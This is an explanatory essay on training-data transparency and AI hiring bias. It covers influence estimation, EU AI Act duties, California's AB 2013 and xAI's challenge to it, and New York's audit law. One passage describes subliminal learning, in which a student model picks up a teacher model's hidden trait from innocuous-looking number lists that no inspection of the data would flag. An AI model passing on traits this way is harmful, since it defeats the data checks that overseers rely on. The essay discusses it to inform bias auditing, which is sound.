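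Open training text is more useful for counting. A researcher could count the passages that describe a sluice inspector as male or female and compare the ratio with that in the model's stories. This would show whether the model exaggerates the imbalance in its training text or merely repeats it. Krieger and colleagues suspected that medical literature led GPT-4 to invent too many male heart patients, but they couldn't check without the training text.

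### Estimating which text mattered

To show that some text caused an answer, an investigator has to know what the model would have done without it:

**influence of a text = P(answer | trained with the text) − P(answer | trained without it)**

Suppose the model recommends an interview for Keller with a probability of 48%, and that the probability would have been 51% if the developer had left out a set of old engineering manuals. The manuals' influence on a recommendation to interview is then −3 percentage points. Measuring this directly means retraining the model without the manuals, and then once more for every other suspect text, which nobody could afford to do for a large model.

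Influence functions estimate how a training document affected a model's answer, without retraining the model. During training, each document slightly changes the model's internal numbers. A document gets a positive score if its change makes the answer more likely and a negative score if it makes the answer less likely. Liu and colleagues say the method works on a small scale but needs too much computing for trillions of tokens, so they matched words instead.

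*TRAK* (2023) describes a method for making such estimates that was designed for larger models. In one test, researchers trained a pretrained language model further on short abstracts and picked out the facts that it got right only afterwards. The model had presumably learned those facts from the abstracts, so the researchers could check whether the method correctly identified which abstracts they came from. This kind of check requires knowing which texts taught the model something, and nobody knows that for a bias against women, which may come from millions of sentences.

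Even an exact figure for each document's effect on a decision could mislead. If 1,000 pages repeat the same claim, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, though removing them all might change the decision. Each page would appear harmless, and the investigator would have to guess which pages to consider together.

A correspondence audit can show whether the model discriminates, so neither kind of tracing is needed for that. Tracing could then help the developer decide what to change.

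### Why harmless-looking data may not mean fair decisions

An inspector who finds nothing wrong with the training text still can't be confident about the model's decisions, partly because the amount of text is a poor guide to its effect. In the Olmo model that Liu and colleagues describe, post-training supplied about 0.03% of the tokens, and someone who read 10,000 randomly chosen documents would see about five from that stage. Yet the bias against older candidates that Bone and colleagues found in Olmo came from example answers used at that stage. The index gives credit for naming the five largest sources of each type of data, but such a list could omit a small set of examples with a large effect.

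A model may also pick up a tendency from text that doesn't mention it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment. They told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers, and the student sometimes acquired the obsession. When asked its favourite animal, it could answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

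An inspector could read every one of those lists and find nothing to object to. If a preference for men's CVs can pass from model to model in the same way, inspecting the text alone would not rule it out. This is a concern because developers now train so much on text written by other models.

The effect may have limits, though. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also produced it in two smaller open models. The 2026 paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a form of training that saves computation by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole model. If that is right, models trained in the ordinary way may be less susceptible. OpenAI doesn't say how its training service works, so the later researchers had to concentrate on open models. A fondness for cats is also very different from a prejudice about who can inspect sluices, and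 the effect may not extend to such prejudices.

### What a description of the data is good for

Even if all this is right, there is still a case for disclosure. Gao and colleagues measured gaps in commercial models without seeing any of their training text, but basic information about that text would have helped them decide what else to measure. So several AI researchers and two organisations went too far when they told an American appeals court that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its data (MLex, *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law*, 2026).

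A description of the training data can show which people it leaves out. Olmo 3's developers say they removed everything not in English, so an employer in Miami who receives CVs in Spanish knows to test the model on those separately. Similarly, a developer that lists the words it used to filter out text warns employers that people whose lives those words describe may be underrepresented. An employer would struggle to discover these gaps by testing, because it wouldn't know where to look.

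Disclosure can also show whether a good test result is reliable. If a published bias test was in the training text, a model may have learned the expected answers and still discriminate against real applicants. None of the 13 companies in the index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

A record of the data also helps settle who is responsible. Suppose Keller's employer finds that its system marks down older applicants. The cause might be the developer's example answers or the employer's own further training on past hiring decisions. Without a record, the developer and the employer can blame each other. If another model wrote some of the training text and the record named it, an inspector would at least know to test that model, which no one could learn from reading the numbers.

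Developers could meet a condition requiring this kind of description, since IBM and the Allen Institute already provide one. The description would improve testing but not replace it. A stricter condition, requiring outsiders to search the full training text before a model is used, would exclude nearly every leading commercial model today, and a model that met it might still treat Keller unfairly.

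### Different duties for developers and employers

Raman and colleagues try to divide the work between the company that provides a model and the one that deploys it. They argue that a provider can't guarantee fairness by choosing its data carefully, because what counts as fair depends on the use. They give the example of a model that, once stripped of racist language, can no longer find the clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning homes. They still want providers to deal with flagrant problems, such as a dataset in which every depiction of a group is offensive.

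They also want providers to study how their development choices affect fairness later. A provider that can't afford the research should disclose enough for others to do it. They want providers to reveal which organisations use their models and for what. Investigators could then check whether a model rejects the same applicants at every employer that uses it, which no single employer can see.

Raman and colleagues ask deployers to disclose what they use the model for, how it draws on a person's history, and which social groups its users belong to, with the most sensitive details reserved for auditors and government agencies. Deployers should also test the system before and after they introduce it, and let outsiders test it too. The tests should use both invented cases, as in a correspondence audit, and real ones, for example by comparing the interview rates of men and women who applied.

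The proposal fits hiring imperfectly, because the recruiter uses the model, not Keller. An employer would have to record which groups its applicants belong to, and some applicants may not want to reveal this. The proposal also doesn't specify what results are good enough. Raman and colleagues expect information to create pressure by itself, though they admit that this isn't guaranteed. They cite audits of predictive policing systems that caused an outcry and led to the systems' suspension or to major changes. A rejected applicant gains little from a published gap between groups if the employer is free to ignore it.

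### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers both data and behaviour. It applies to companies that offer AI in the EU wherever they are based, including in the United States (see the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring open data. But a summary doesn't let people search the training text, and this duty doesn't require providers to show how their models treat people.

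The Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants and, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, those that assess a person's creditworthiness. The data used to develop such a system must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as free of errors and gaps as possible. Raman and colleagues point out that an early draft required data with no errors or gaps at all, a standard that no large collection of text could meet. Providers must also look for biases in the data and take steps to correct them.

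It's unclear how this rule applies to a hiring tool built on somebody else's language model. The tool's maker has probably never seen the model's pretraining text, and nobody can say whether trillions of words from the web are "sufficiently representative" of applicants for a job inspecting sluices. The rule makes more sense for data the maker controls, such as the CVs it uses to adapt or test the model.

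High-risk systems must also be accurate enough for their purpose and allow for human oversight, and a provider must assess its system against the requirements before putting it on the market. This is the closest the Act comes to "wait until it can be inspected". For hiring and credit, though, the provider normally does the assessment itself, so a system can reach the market without any outside inspection.

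None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them less than a month before that date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that they now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit. Until then, the Act's high-risk requirements don't apply when an employer in the EU has a language model read Keller's CV, although ordinary discrimination and privacy law still does.

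The same regulation makes it easier to test for bias using sensitive data, which includes information about race, health and religion. EU privacy law generally forbids companies from processing such data, which stops an employer from checking whether its system rejects more applicants from one ethnic group. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a new exception that lets the provider of a high-risk system use sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and synthetic or anonymised data wouldn't be enough. The provider must secure the data, limit their reuse, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) adds that the exception now also covers deployers and systems that aren't high-risk.

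The exception matters most for checks on real applicants. A correspondence audit doesn't need it, because the applicants are invented, and neither does a comparison of men and women, because EU law doesn't class sex as sensitive data. But a company that wants to know how real disabled applicants fare has to know which applicants are disabled. The new rule removes one excuse for not checking, but it doesn't require anyone outside the high-risk category to check.

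### California's law and xAI's challenge

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI released since the start of 2022 to publish information about their training data. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) notes that the law applies to generative AI systems generally, not only to high-risk ones.

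A developer must post a "high-level summary" on its website covering 12 topics. According to Popular AI, these include the datasets' sources or owners, their size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected them, whether and why it cleaned them, and whether it used synthetic data. None of the topics covers which groups the text represents. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that developers don't have to report on bias or what they do about it.

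An employer can learn very little from the summaries so far. OpenAI's summary sorts the data for all its systems into broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data, and says collection began around 2018. It's unclear whether that is enough, because the law doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup gives the example of a developer that bought several datasets through one broker. If a list of sources is enough, the public might learn little more than the broker's name. The law also has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

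xAI sued anyway, on December 29, 2025. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, is too vague to follow, and violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Sokhansanj thinks the trade-secret claim looks weak while OpenAI and Anthropic can apparently comply with general statements that give nothing away. There is a catch for anyone who wants real disclosure, however. The vaguer the summaries that California accepts, the safer the law is in court and the less use it is to Keller's employer.

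On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law during the case. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI appealed, and the two sides' briefs focused on how strictly courts should review a law that requires such statements. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. Bernal applied an intermediate test. California wants a more lenient one, arguing that the summaries are plain facts about a product. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also supports a relaxed standard, on the grounds that a few large companies otherwise control what the public knows about these systems.

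California's lawyers also say the summaries help people work out where a model's biases might come from. That argument is weakened because none of the 12 topics covers the people in the data. At the hearing on November 18, Danielle Forrest, one of the appeal judges, asked the state where its power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the law remains in force.

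A ruling for xAI could affect much more than this law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad free-speech ruling would endanger AI disclosure laws in several states. Colorado's new documentation duties might be vulnerable to the same argument. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to other laws. If xAI also won its broadest free-speech argument against Colorado, states might be unable to require AI companies to make their models' answers fairer or to describe the text the models were trained on, though states could still regulate what employers do with those answers.

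### Which rules make anyone wait

The laws differ in what they require and in whether anything must happen before a company may use a system. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring tools and relies only on the tools' results.

| Rule | Information about data | Tested behaviour | Condition before release or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU summary for general-purpose models | Public summary of content | None | No approval |
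| EU duties for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Quality standards and a search for bias | Accuracy for the intended purpose | The provider's assessment, usually its own for hiring and credit |
| California's AB 2013 | Public summary on 12 topics | None | The developer must post the summary |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | None | Selection rates by sex and race | An independent audit within the past year |

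AB 2013 requires developers to post their summary before each release, but nobody has to approve it. The EU's high-risk rules cover both data and behaviour, and they could keep a bad system off the market if providers assess themselves honestly or regulators check. Only the New York law forbids employers to use a hiring tool until an independent auditor has measured how it treats different groups. It sets no pass mark, so an employer whose audit shows a large gap may publish the figures and keep using the tool.
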